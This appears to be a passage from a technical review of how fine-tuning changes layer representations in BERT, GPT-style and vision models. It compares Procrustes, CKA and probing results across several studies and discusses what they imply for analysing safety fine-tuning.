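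Fine-tuning can move a layer's representations a long way while preserving much of their arrangement. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) grouped words by their labels, such as noun or verb, and measured the distances between the groups at each layer of BERT-base. In a two-dimensional projection, the centres of the groups moved by at most about 3 units at layer 2 and by up to 13 at layer 12. Yet the distances between groups in the upper layers still had a correlation of more than 0.5 with the distances before fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the original structure. This conclusion is generous for correlations near 0.5, which account for only a quarter of the variance.

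None of these studies established why the upper layers change more, and Zhou and Srikumar say that their analysis does not reveal the reason. One possible cause is backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each weight. It starts from the error at the output and passes a gradient back through the network one layer at a time. If the gradient shrinks on the way, the lower layers receive small updates even when changing them would help with the task. Merchant and colleagues mention this as a possible first-order explanation. Wu and colleagues agreed in a footnote with a reviewer who said their pattern looked like a natural consequence of backpropagation.

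### 240 runs and a nearly universal slope

Billa tested both the pattern and this explanation on 15 models, from BERT-base with 110 million parameters to a Pythia model with 6.9 billion. All but two are transformers. The exceptions are Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a recurrent network, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Every run started from a pretrained model.

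Fine-tuning in these experiments meant further training on Wikipedia sentences with one of four objectives. Two were the model's own pretraining objective and restoring missing stretches of text. The other two, SimCSE and Barlow Twins, were contrastive objectives, which train the model to give similar vectors to two versions of the same sentence. The BERT models had a fifth option, judging whether two sentences were consecutive in a text. None of the experiments used instruction tuning, preference training, or any task with a safety aim.

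To summarise each profile, Billa fitted a straight line to the Procrustes distances $\Delta$ from the pretrained start at the seven relative depths $d$:

$$\Delta(d) = \alpha d + \beta.$$

The slope $\alpha$ is positive if change tends to grow towards the output. For example, further training BERT-base on its pretraining objective, filling in masked words, gave a distance that rose from 0.066 at the lowest depth to 0.330 at the final layer, with a slope of 0.265.

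The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs under standard training. The exception was a run on CodeGen, a model for computer code, with a slope of −0.03. "Standard" covers five setups, two of which favour the upper layers by design: one freezes the bottom half of the network, and the other gives lower layers a smaller learning rate. The result doesn't depend on those two, because all 38 runs with the same learning rate at every layer also had positive slopes. Of the 50 runs outside these 190, 20 used the control described in the next subsection, 16 were repeats with other random seeds and 14 used larger models.

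The pattern also held in larger models. For next-word prediction, slopes were between 0.179 and 0.219 in four OPT models from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and between 0.131 and 0.174 in four Pythia models of similar sizes. Billa used low-rank adapters instead of full fine-tuning for the models above 1.4 billion parameters.

The slope can be positive even when an earlier layer changed more than the final one. In Pythia-160M trained on SimCSE, the distance was 0.132 at the lowest depth, jumped to 0.979 a quarter of the way up, stayed above 1.1 from depth 0.40 to 0.90, and fell to 0.571 at the final layer. The fitted slope is still 0.418, mostly because the first point is so low. Billa describes the profiles in all 189 runs as rising steadily or nearly so, but the full tables don't support this for Pythia-160M and CodeGen. In 13 of the 40 standard runs on these two models, at least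 one earlier layer changed more than the final layer.

How concentrated the change appears also depends heavily on the measure. By CKA, the final layer accounts for 98% of the total change across the seven depths in GPT-2 medium and 100% in OPT-125M, against 41% in BERT-base and 47% in Pythia-160M. Billa concludes that architecture determines how widely change spreads through the network. By Procrustes distance, however, the final layer's share in the standard next-word run is only about 62% for GPT-2 and 56% for OPT. CKA is insensitive to small changes, so modest changes in the lower layers add almost nothing to the total when the top layer changes a lot.

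OPT's hidden states may add to the effect. In one OPT run, a layer with a Procrustes distance of 0.257 had a CKA of 0.999, while a BERT-base layer with a distance of 0.243 had a CKA of 0.953. This is probably because a few very large directions dominate OPT's representations and barely moved. If so, the 100% figure describes those directions better than it describes the layer as a whole.

CKA's upward bias with few inputs also applies here, because the 290 comparison texts are fewer than the hidden states' dimensions. As a result, $1-\text{CKA}$ tends to understate the change. Procrustes distance can also understate it, because with more dimensions than texts, a rotation can line up even unrelated vectors fairly well. CKA's bias was clearly not overwhelming everywhere, since CKA fell to 0.08 in the middle layers in the Pythia SimCSE run. But the size of the bias can vary from layer to layer,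 so it could distort the shape of a profile.

Billa also looked at what makes a profile steep. Before any training, he computed the gradient each objective would produce at the final layer and measured how far it differed from the pretraining objective's gradient. In 8 of the 9 smaller models, objectives whose gradients differed more tended to produce steeper slopes. The evidence is suggestive at best because each model had only four or five objectives, though a sign test across the models gives a p-value of about 0.039.

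The task of recognising consecutive sentences produced the steepest slope in BERT-base, 1.09 on average. The pretrained model's classifier for this task labelled 88% of the sentence pairs as consecutive, when only half were. Most examples therefore pushed the representations in the same direction to correct this error. A consistent training signal may matter as much as an unfamiliar one.

### Making the updates equal

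To test the explanation from backpropagation, Billa repeated 20 of the runs with what he calls an equal-step control. Let $W_\ell$ be all the weights of layer $\ell$ and $\Delta W_\ell$ the update that the optimiser proposes for them in one training step. The control keeps the direction of the update but changes its length:

$$W_\ell \leftarrow W_\ell + \tau\,\frac{\|W_\ell\|}{\|\Delta W_\ell\|}\,\Delta W_\ell, \qquad \tau = 0.001.$$

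The control rescales each layer's update so that its weights move by 0.1% of their own norm at every step. Suppose the weights of layers 2 and 11 each have a norm of 100, and the optimiser proposes an update of norm 0.02 for layer 2 and 0.2 for layer 11. The control rescales both updates to a norm of 0.1. If larger updates near the output fully explained the slope, it should disappear.

The result depended partly on how a model's layers are wired. BERT, OPT and GPT-2 use sequential blocks, where attention adds its output to the residual stream before the MLP reads the stream. In the parallel blocks of Pythia and CodeGen, attention and the MLP both read the same stream, and the layer adds their outputs together. The table gives the slope under standard training, then with equal steps.

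| Model (block type) | Pretraining objective | Missing spans | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (sequential) | 0.265 → 0.238 | 0.234 → 0.239 | 0.546 → 0.668 | 0.639 → 0.666 |
| OPT-125M (sequential) | 0.208 → 0.296 | 0.187 → 0.385 | 0.332 → −0.233 | 0.304 → 0.348 |
| GPT-2 medium (sequential) | 0.513 → 0.605 | 0.438 → 0.595 | 0.849 → −0.006 | 0.648 → 0.384 |
| Pythia-160M (parallel) | 0.131 → 0.000 | 0.179 → 0.018 | 0.418 → −0.106 | 0.283 → −0.236 |
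| CodeGen-350M (parallel) | 0.272 → 0.160 | 0.314 → 0.162 | 0.397 → −0.146 | 0.278 → −0.159 |

By Billa's count, the slope persists in 10 of 12 cases with sequential blocks and in 2 of 8 with parallel blocks. The second count does not include Pythia's 0.018, which is positive but close to zero. The slope also depends on the objective. In the four models that predict the next word (all but BERT), it stays positive in 7 of 8 cases with the two language-modelling objectives, including the 0.018, but in only 2 of 8 with the contrastive ones. Billa's explanation is that contrastive objectives send almost no gradient to the lower layers of these models, so the control scales up tiny updates, which are mostly noise, to the same relative size as all the others.

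The slopes conceal a good deal, as the full profiles for the pretraining objective make clear:

| Procrustes distance at depth | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, standard | 0.066 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.243 | 0.330 |
| BERT-base, equal steps | 0.292 | 0.307 | 0.314 | 0.363 | 0.410 | 0.452 | 0.512 |
| Pythia-160M, standard | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.088 | 0.094 | 0.124 | 0.160 | 0.278 |
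| Pythia-160M, equal steps | 0.373 | 0.805 | 0.956 | 0.881 | 0.767 | 0.702 | 0.479 |

In BERT-base, the final layer changed five times as much as the lowest layer under standard training, but less than twice as much with equal steps. BERT-base counts as a case where the slope survived, which is true in absolute terms, but most of the relative difference between the top and bottom of the network disappeared.

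With equal steps, the change in Pythia peaks 40% of the way up the network and falls off on both sides. The best straight line through this hump happens to be flat, so Pythia's slope of zero does not mean that all layers changed equally.

The control also didn't hold the total amount of change constant. Billa chose $\tau$ to produce about as much change as standard training, but in these two examples the distances add up to about twice as much for BERT-base (after one pass through the data instead of three) and five times as much for Pythia. Procrustes distance cannot exceed 1.41, and OPT's equal-step run on SimCSE has distances of 1.12 or more at every depth except the last. That leaves little room for the distances to rise or fall with depth, and the run may be better evidence of what happens when training scrambles a small network than of where ordinary fine-tuning acts.

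Billa could repeat the control in only two larger models, with next-word prediction as the only objective. The slope was 0.099 in OPT-1.3B, down from 0.296 in OPT-125M, and 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B, up from zero in Pythia-160M. He describes the difference between the block types as narrowing, but it also changes sign. OPT's slope was 0.296 higher than Pythia's at the smaller size and 0.166 lower at the larger. (The paper's main text gives the first difference as 0.165, which doesn't match its tables.) With one run per model, we can't tell whether block type stops mattering as models grow or whether these slopes vary a lot. The five smaller models also differ in training data and tokenizer, so even the original contrast between block types may have another cause.

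The rising profile therefore partly reflects the size of each layer's updates, to a degree that varies with the model and objective. This is clearest for the contrastive objectives in Pythia and CodeGen, where the slope becomes negative when the relative updates are equal. A slope that remains positive still doesn't show that the task is represented near the output. Changes in earlier layers carry through to the final layer, so the profile could rise even if each layer contributed equally. Equal relative updates also don't guarantee equal effects on the output, as Billa acknowledges.

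By default, we should therefore expect safety fine-tuning to change upper layers more than lower ones. If a model's upper layers change most after it learns to refuse, that alone is not evidence that refusal is specific to those layers. It would be more informative to find that the layer-by-layer changes differ from those in a general fine-tuning run with the same model, optimiser and number of steps.

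### Middle layers that seem to matter whatever the data

*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same middle layers are the most susceptible to fine-tuning whatever data it uses, and that researchers can identify them in advance. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, these are roughly layers 8 to 14. Liu and colleagues used a different measure from the one behind the profile that rises all the way to the output, so the two results may not conflict.

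They made two measurements. The first uses only the model before fine-tuning and compares each layer with its neighbours:

$$\delta^\ell = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{\substack{j=-k \\ j\neq 0}}^{k} \text{CKA}\big(X^{(\ell)}, X^{(\ell+j)}\big).$$

Here $X^{(\ell)}$ contains the last token's hidden state at layer $\ell$ for each text, and $k$ is 2, so the formula averages over two layers on either side. Liu and colleagues call the layers with the lowest scores change-point layers, because the representation changes quickly there as a text passes through the network. The scores describe a single model and don't measure changes caused by fine-tuning.

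For the second, they restored five consecutive layers of the fine-tuned model to their earlier weights and measured the loss on held-out examples from the task. If restoring a block raises the loss a lot, they call the layer at its centre critical. They did this for five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each fine-tuned separately on five datasets of instructions, mathematics problems and questions. Each model's layers ranked similarly across datasets, with average rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.87.

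The two measurements also agreed. Restoring layers with low $\delta^\ell$ tended to do the most damage, with rank correlations between −0.51 and −0.97 across the 25 combinations of model and dataset. Liu and colleagues infer that the layers where the representation shifts most before fine-tuning change most significantly during it. But neither measurement captures how far a layer moved from its state before fine-tuning, which is what a depth profile shows.

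Both results could easily hold in the same model, with the largest change at the output and the critical layers in the middle. Suppose fine-tuning makes a small adjustment at layer 12, and the later layers carry it forward and amplify it. Each layer's distance from its pretrained state then grows towards the output. Restoring layers 10 to 14 removes the adjustment and raises the loss sharply, while restoring a block near the top raises it less, because those layers were mostly passing on a change that began below them.

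The experiments overlap too little to show whether this is what happens. Liu and colleagues never centred a block on the layers closest to the input or the output, so their ranking leaves out the final layer, where the change in Billa's runs was usually largest. The starting checkpoints also differ, since Billa used only pretrained models. When Liu and colleagues tried a pretrained model, the base version of LLaMA-2-7B, the link between the two measurements was weak or absent, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.15. Pretraining alone doesn't seem to make change-point layers good predictors of critical layers, as they are in the chat version.

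The strength of the correlations also needs some caution, because both measurements vary smoothly with depth. Neighbouring blocks share four of their five layers, and $\delta^\ell$ is an average over neighbours. Two smooth curves over about thirty layers can have a high rank correlation without much independent evidence. When Liu and colleagues used blocks of three layers in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the correlation weakened from −0.84 to −0.70 on one dataset and from −0.84 to −0.64 on another. It was still substantial, so smoothing is unlikely to explain all of it.

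CKA gives more weight to large directions, which affects these results too. In the two LLaMA-2 chat models, the dips in $\delta^\ell$ closely followed changes in the three largest principal components on nearly every dataset. A layer that reorganised only its smaller directions would not stand out as a change point. The bias from using few inputs may also affect the results, since Liu and colleagues held out only 300 test examples for each of the two instruction datasets.

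The claim that the data makes no difference also goes beyond the evidence. All five datasets pair a written request or question with a written answer, and the models had already learned to respond in that form. Dependency parsing, the task that changed BERT's layers furthest down, does not involve writing an answer. Refusing harmful requests does, but refusals are far more uniform than the answers in any of the five datasets. These experiments do not show whether the same middle layers would be critical for refusal.

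## How to tell the influence of the pretrained start from the amount of change

A depth profile shows how far each layer moved from its pretrained state, but not how much that state still affects the layer. The pretrained start influences a layer to the extent that the layer would have ended up different if the same fine-tuning had started from different weights.

Suppose a model has only two weights. Some fine-tuning data might require the first weight to be 5 but allow any value for the second, so training moves the first to 5 and leaves the second unchanged. Other data might require the first weight to be 5 and the second to be 3. The table compares training on each kind of data from a pretrained start and from an alternative start, (0, −2).

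| Weights the data determine | Pretrained start | End | Change | End from (0, −2) | Distance between the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (5, 3) | (5, 3) | 0 | (5, −2) | 5 |
| First only | (0, 3) | (5, 3) | 5 | (5, −2) | 5 |
| Both | (5, 3) | (5, 3) | 0 | (5, 3) | 0 |
| Both | (0, 3) | (5, 3) | 5 | (5, 3) | 0 |

The amount of change depends on how far the pretrained weights were from fitting the fine-tuning data, and the influence of the start depends on what the data leave undetermined, so neither can be calculated from the other. A large network has far more weights than a small fine-tuning set can determine, so the start could have a lot of influence. Nobody can identify the undetermined part of a real network directly, as we can here, so researchers have to repeat the training from a different start to measure that influence.

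### The comparisons that influence requires

Two runs from different starts will never match exactly, so the baseline is again a pair of runs from the same start that differ only in their random seed. For a similarity score $s_l$ at layer $l$, such as CKA, a simple measure of influence is

$$I_l = \bar{s}_l(\text{same start}) - \bar{s}_l(\text{different starts}),$$

where the bars are averages over pairs of runs on the same data. A value near zero means that the start left no trace that this score can detect. The different start is usually a set of random weights, in which case researchers call it training from scratch. It helps to compare two from-scratch runs as well, because a random start can also leave a trace.

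Many studies compare the fine-tuned model only with its own start, which can be misleading. In *Keeping Representation Similarity in Finetuning for Medical Image Analysis*, Zu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained ViT-B/16, a 12-layer vision transformer that treats patches of an image as tokens, on five sets of medical images. At the last layer before the classifier, the fine-tuned models had an average CKA of 0.52 with the pretrained model, while models trained from scratch had an average of 0.45. The from-scratch model was slightly closer to the pretrained one than the fine-tuned model was on skin lesions (0.36 against 0.32) and pathology images (0.67 against 0.58).

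The fine-tuned models had an average task score of 72.0, compared with 51.0 for the from-scratch models, so pretraining mattered more than we might conclude from these similarity scores alone. The shared architecture and images probably account for much of the similarity, and the uncorrected CKA formula may have raised both CKA scores.

*Pretrained Event Classification Model for High Energy Physics Analysis* (Ho, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared each fine-tuned model with the pretrained model it started from and with a model trained from scratch. The network has about 400,000 parameters and classifies particle collisions. Its encoders process the properties of the particles, the middle stages pass information between particles, and the decoder prepares the final answer. The CKA scores were as follows.

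| Part of the network | Fine-tuned and its own start | Fine-tuned and from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders | nearly 1.0 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Middle stages | 0.8–0.95 for most tasks | 0.2–0.5 |
| Decoder | 0.4–0.9 | 0.8–1.0 for nearly all tasks |

The encoders changed least, but training from scratch produced almost the same encoders. The middle stages also changed little, and they ended up quite different from those trained from scratch. The decoder changed most and ended up close to the one trained from scratch. So the pretrained start seems to have mattered most in the middle stages, which we could not have learned from the first column of scores.

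The bias from too few inputs is small here, at about 0.06 for unrelated data, because the layers have 64 columns and the comparison used 1,024 collisions. The fine-tuning recipe limited the change, since the pretrained layers were trained at a tenth of the learning rate used for training from scratch. The comparisons also leave out pairs of from-scratch runs. If those pairs also score between 0.2 and 0.5 in the middle stages, any starting point affects the representations there, and we can infer less from the result about what pretraining taught the network.

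### Retinal photographs and chest X-rays

Much of the early evidence comes from medical imaging. Researchers there often start from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs, but sometimes have enough medical images to train from scratch. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, a convolutional image network, to detect eye disease from about 250,000 retinal photographs. The area under the ROC curve was 96.7% when training started from pretrained weights and 96.4% when it started from random ones. Because the scores were so close, they used CCA to look for the effect of pretraining in the representations.

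| CCA similarity between two trained networks | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained start | 0.865 | 0.559 | 0.421 | 0.343 | 0.313 |
| Different random starts | 0.647 | 0.369 | 0.277 | 0.256 | 0.276 |
| Difference | 0.218 | 0.191 | 0.144 | 0.086 | 0.037 |

They concluded that pretraining mostly affects the lowest layers. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the pretrained runs started from the same weights and the random runs did not. In ResNet-50, the first layer changes little during training, even from random weights. The similarity between two networks' first layers before training predicted their similarity afterwards, with $R^2$ values of 0.75 and 0.84 in two comparisons. Two runs from the same random weights would therefore probably end with similar first layers too.

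The small difference in block 4 means that the pretrained runs varied almost as much among themselves as the from-scratch runs did. The two groups could still have learned different representations. In a separate comparison of the top two stages of ResNet-50, Raghu and colleagues found that from-scratch runs were noticeably more similar to one another than to runs from pretrained weights, so pretraining did affect the representations near the output.

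Some of the influence comes from the scale of the pretrained weights rather than from learned features. In another experiment, they drew new random weights for each layer but kept the mean and variance of the pretrained weights, which preserves their scale and destroys everything else. With 10,000 training images, ResNet-50 scored 93.3% from ordinary random weights, 94.4% from random weights matched to the pretrained scale, and 94.8% from the pretrained weights. Scale alone gave nearly three quarters of the benefit. They also found that synthetic edge detectors worked as well in the first layer as the pretrained weights.

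A year later, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang used CKA to make all four comparisons for ResNet-50 on chest X-rays (*What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, 2020).

| CKA | First layer | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and its own start | 0.623 | 0.459 | 0.290 | 0.188 | 0.045 |
| Two fine-tuned runs | 0.671 | 0.823 | 0.605 | 0.409 | 0.163 |
| Fine-tuned and from scratch | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.081 |
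| Two from-scratch runs | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.042 |

The pretrained start can still influence the result when fine-tuning changes a network a lot. In stage 3, the fine-tuned network had a similarity score of only 0.188 with its start, but two fine-tuned runs scored 0.409 with each other and almost zero with a network trained from scratch. Much of the change was therefore the same in both runs and depended on the pretrained start. By the measure $I_l$, the start's influence falls from 0.82 in stage 1 to 0.08 in stage 4.

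The near-zero scores are hard to reconcile with other work, including the similarity of 0.647 that Raghu and colleagues found between first layers trained from different random starts. CCA and CKA are different measures, but the gap is very large. I trust the order of the rows more than the exact numbers.

Neyshabur and colleagues also examined the weights directly. For two trained networks with weights $\Theta$ and $\tilde\Theta$, they tested the mixtures

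$$\Theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\Theta + \lambda\tilde\Theta, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

When both networks were fine-tuned from the pretrained weights, the mixtures generally performed as well as the two originals, and some did slightly better. The two runs stayed in one low-loss region, meaning a connected set of weights that all work about equally well. Mixtures of from-scratch networks performed much worse, even when both runs began from identical random weights, a control that the CCA comparison lacked. So sharing a start is not enough to keep two runs together, at least in weight space.

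The distances between weights are consistent with this. On clip art, fine-tuning moved the network 157 units from its pretrained weights. Two fine-tuned runs ended 178 units apart, compared with 822 for two runs trained from scratch. But two networks can be in the same low-loss region and still have different representations. The fine-tuned X-ray networks had no barrier between them, yet their CKA in stage 4 was only 0.163.

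### Fine-tuning on random labels

The amount of change also depends on whether the fine-tuning data contain a pattern the network can use. Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, tested this with a small convolutional network of four blocks. They pretrained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 more photographs from the same collection. Numbering the classes from 0 to 9, they replaced each label $y$ with

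$$y_d = (y + Y) \bmod 10,$$

where $Y$ is a random whole number from 0 to $d$. All the labels are correct when $d$ is 0. When $d$ is 9, they are completely random, and the network can do no better than memorise them.

Whether more random labels increased or decreased the amount of change, measured by CKA, depended on the starting weights. When the network started from pretrained weights, more random labels produced a larger change, and correct labels hardly changed the early layers. When it started from random weights, more random labels produced less change, especially in the early layers.

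In another condition, Goerttler and Obermayer shifted every label by the same amount, so all the pictures of one class received the name of another. The network had to learn ten new answers, but pictures of the same class still shared a label. Its early layers changed more than with correct labels but much less than with random ones, which helps rule out the simplest explanation, that any new answer disrupts the network.

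After training on completely random labels, the network's representations were more similar to those of the randomly initialized network before pretraining than to those of the pretrained network. Goerttler and Obermayer describe this as unlearning, but fine-tuning could also make the network resemble its untrained state without restoring it. Pretraining groups pictures by class, and anything that breaks up those groups might leave an arrangement based mostly on simple visual similarity, which an untrained network also produces. A comparison with a network trained from scratch on the same random labels would show directly whether the pretrained start still had any influence, but the experiment did not include one.

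Refusals follow a fairly consistent pattern, so if the result carries over to language models, safety examples should change the early layers less than the same number of arbitrary responses would. This is only a guess, because this network was so small and its task so different.

### Larger pretraining sets and larger changes

A model with more pretraining can change more when it is fine-tuned, though we might expect it to change less. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several ViT-B/16 models on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects. They used CKA to compare each model's representations before and after fine-tuning. In every model, deeper layers changed more than earlier ones. The models with the largest pretraining sets, LAION-2B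 (two billion images) and an OpenAI collection of 400 million, changed much more than the others, particularly in the earlier layers.

This comparison can't separate the effect of dataset size from that of content, because the data source and training objective also differed. The two large sets pair images with captions from the web, and the models trained on them learned to match each image with its caption, a method called CLIP. The other models learned to classify labelled ImageNet pictures, from a set of at most 14 million.

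A better test of dataset size uses three CLIP models with the same architecture, ViT-B/32, pretrained on LAION sets of different sizes. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one of eight ImageNet variants at a time and measured its accuracy, rather than CKA, on the other seven.

| Pretraining set | Average accuracy before fine-tuning | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, 100 million images | 38.6% | 31.3% |
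| LAION, 400 million images | 42.6% | 18.8% |
| LAION, 2 billion images | 48.7% | 15.7% |

The model with the most pretraining data began with the highest accuracy and ended with the lowest. The ViT-B/32 model pretrained on OpenAI's separate collection of 400 million images lost 27.0 points, close to the 23.8 points lost with 400 million LAION images. Two CLIP models with another architecture, pretrained on 12 and 15 million images, lost 7.1 and 2.6 points, so the CLIP method alone does not cause the collapse. The size of the pretraining dataset therefore looks like a better explanation than its content, although the LAION sets may also differ in how their creators selected the images.

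But the effect depends heavily on the training recipe. After a switch to AdamW and a much smaller learning rate, a LAION-2B model that had lost 38.1 points lost only 4.8. Hwang and colleagues point out that the LAION-2B and OpenAI models were still the two worst in that group. In a second group, however, where the CLIP models had no intermediate training on ImageNet, the losses were 2.2 points with 400 million LAION images, 2.6 with two billion and 0.9 with the OpenAI set, so the size of the LAION set made almost no difference at that setting. The original recipe may have moved some sets of weights much further than others, much as unequal updates helped produce the depth profiles in Billa's experiments.

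These starts still mattered a great deal despite the large change. After the same fine-tuning, accuracy on the other image sets was about twice as high from the 100-million start as from the two-billion one, so the larger pretraining set made the result worse. Whether more pretraining also makes a language model revert more readily after safety training is a separate question, with its own evidence.

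### What is practical for language models

Almost all of the layer-by-layer evidence on language models comes from comparing a fine-tuned model with its own pretrained start. A second run from the same start requires only one more round of fine-tuning. Researchers could also use a collection like the BERT models that Ding and colleagues fine-tuned from different pretraining seeds to estimate the influence of starting from one pretrained model rather than another.

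Training from scratch on the fine-tuning data also takes little compute, but it usually isn't informative for language models. A network can learn to read retinal photographs from 250,000 examples, but 2,000 refusals are too few to teach it English. In experiments by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B learned almost no mathematics when trained from random weights. The hidden states of a model trained this way would differ from a fine-tuned model's at nearly every layer, simply because it had never learned the language. Neyshabur and colleagues warn that transfer works differently in text than in images, partly because untrained representations are not equally useful in the two domains.

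A second pretraining run with a different seed would be a better control. This is feasible for a model the size of BERT, but hardly anyone would repeat 32 trillion tokens of pretraining just for a comparison. Starting fine-tuning from checkpoints saved earlier in pretraining takes less compute. When Neyshabur and colleagues did this with image networks, accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving with later checkpoints until about epoch 60 of pretraining, while accuracy on simple line drawings levelled off by epoch 10. For language models, this method would show when pretraining starts to influence a given layer, although checkpoints from one run have so much in common that the comparison will tend to understate that influence.

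Researchers can also reset some layers to random weights before fine-tuning. Raghu and colleagues did this and found that keeping only the first layer's pretrained weights gave the largest single gain in training speed. In a language model, resetting a layer would remove what it had learned and send unfamiliar vectors to the pretrained layers above it, so both effects would contribute to any drop in performance. Another approach measures the influence of pretraining by the amount of fine-tuning data it replaces.

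For safety training, the most useful experiment that needs only modest compute is probably to fine-tune both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned checkpoint of one model on the same safety examples, with at least two seeds for each. If runs from different checkpoints end up as similar at some layer as runs from the same checkpoint, then instruction tuning has no detectable influence on that layer after safety training. This would not measure the influence of pretraining itself, because both checkpoints come from the same pretraining run.

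## How the amount of fine-tuning data changes the result

A fine-tuning set of 300,000 examples usually changes a model more than a set of 1,000, but the comparison involves more than the number of examples. The larger set is usually more varied. At a fixed number of epochs (passes through the data), it also produces more updates to the weights:

$$\text{updates} = \frac{\text{examples} \times \text{epochs}}{\text{batch size}}$$

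The learning rate scales the size of each update, and developers often choose a different one for a different amount of data. Most comparisons of large and small sets change at least two of these factors at once. Safety fine-tuning sets are typically small, so a safety run might leave most layers largely unchanged because of the content of its data or because the run was short.

### Five tasks at several sizes

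Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) ran the most direct test in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on five tasks with training sets of very different sizes. In QQP (364,000 question pairs) and MRPC (3,600 sentence pairs), the model judges whether two texts mean the same thing. MNLI (393,000 pairs) is the inference task from the earlier BERT studies. In SST-2 (67,000 sentences) the model classifies sentiment, and in CoLA (8,500 sentences) it judges whether a sentence is grammatical. They then repeated the training on random subsets of 7,000, 2,500 and 1,000 examples. Each run lasted five epochs, and they kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data.

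Linear probes were trained on the layers of each frozen model. One was trained to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. The table gives this probe's accuracy on the pretrained model and the change, in percentage points, after fine-tuning.

| Task and layer | Pretrained accuracy | Full set | 7,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP, layer 2 | 53.60% | +1.93 | +0.68 | +0.35 | −0.26 |
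| QQP, layer 7 | 75.93% | −12.63 | −1.55 | −0.05 | +0.60 |
| QQP, layer 11 | 82.39% | −26.97 | −3.78 | −1.05 | −2.46 |
| QQP, layer 12 | 83.23% | −29.12 | −5.70 | −1.81 | −3.00 |
| MNLI, layer 12 | 83.23% | −19.52 | −8.84 | −6.44 | −3.14 |
| SST-2, layer 12 | 83.23% | −5.77 | −4.87 | −3.40 | −3.20 |
| MRPC, layer 12 | 83.23% | −3.87 | – | −3.45 | −2.31 |
| CoLA, layer 12 | 83.23% | +6.22 | +6.09 | +5.56 | +4.85 |

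After fine-tuning on all of QQP, the probe's accuracy at layer 12 fell to 54.11%, where guessing would give about 50%. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, it fell by only 3 points. A second probe, which tested whether a random word had replaced one of the originals, showed a similar pattern. Its accuracy at layer 12 fell by 10.45 points after fine-tuning on all of QQP and by 0.65 after fine-tuning on 7,000 examples. Small differences in the table mean little, because most runs used a single random seed and the few that Mehrafarin and colleagues repeated varied by about a point either way.

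Probe accuracy at layer 2 stayed stable, but it was only 3.6 points above chance before fine-tuning, so it had little room to fall. Layers 7 and 12 allow a fairer comparison. Training on all of QQP removed about 49% of the probe's above-chance accuracy at layer 7 and 88% at layer 12, so the loss did increase with depth.

The change in probing performance seems to depend a good deal on the fine-tuning task as well as the amount of data. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that larger sets move performance further from the pretrained model's whatever the task. But in their table, fine-tuning on 67,000 SST-2 examples lowered performance on the word-order probe less than fine-tuning on 7,000 MNLI examples did. CoLA improved it at every size, presumably because swapping two words usually makes a sentence ungrammatical, and CoLA trains the model to detect ungrammatical sentences.

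These probe scores don't measure how similar the representations are before and after fine-tuning, so a fall of 29 points does not mean that 29% of the representation changed. A probe can drop to chance while CKA barely moves, as in the four-input example, and the reverse can also happen. CoLA training may have changed layer 12 considerably while making word order easier to read from it. Results also depend on the probe, even within a single task. After MNLI training, the word-order probe lost almost 20 points, while Merchant and colleagues' probe for relations between words lost less than one.

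### More examples or more updates

Over five epochs, a model trained on all of QQP receives 52 times as many updates as one trained on 7,000 examples. To find out whether the number of updates or the variety of examples caused the damage, Mehrafarin and colleagues trained on the full datasets for one epoch, then trained on the smaller sets for the same number of updates. For QQP, this took about 52 passes through the 7,000 examples and about 146 through the 2,500. The next table combines these runs with the earlier ones.

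| Change in the word-order probe at layer 12 | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Full set, five epochs | −29.12 | −19.52 |
| Full set, one epoch | −9.98 | −17.41 |
| 7,000 examples, as many updates as that one epoch | −10.08 | −15.93 |
| 2,500 examples, as many updates as that one epoch | −8.17 | −15.84 |
| 7,000 examples, five epochs | −5.70 | −8.84 |
| 2,500 examples, five epochs | −1.81 | −6.44 |

When trained for the same number of updates, the small sets did nearly as much damage as the full ones. This is good evidence that the number of updates matters more for this probe than the variety of the examples. The four extra epochs on QQP also support this, since they lowered the score by another 19 points without adding new examples.

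However, the paper overstates how much of the gap the control closed. It compares a difference of about 24 points between the full and the 7,000-example QQP models with a difference of 0.1 when updates were equal, but the first figure comes from five epochs on the full set and the second from one. After one epoch on the full set, the score had fallen only 10 points, so the control closed a gap of about 4 points for QQP and 9 for MNLI. Matching all five epochs of QQP would have taken about 260 passes through the 7,000 examples, and nobody ran that test. By then the model would probably have memorised the answers, its errors would be close to zero, and the updates would be very small. The largest fall in the study might therefore still depend on having hundreds of thousands of different examples.

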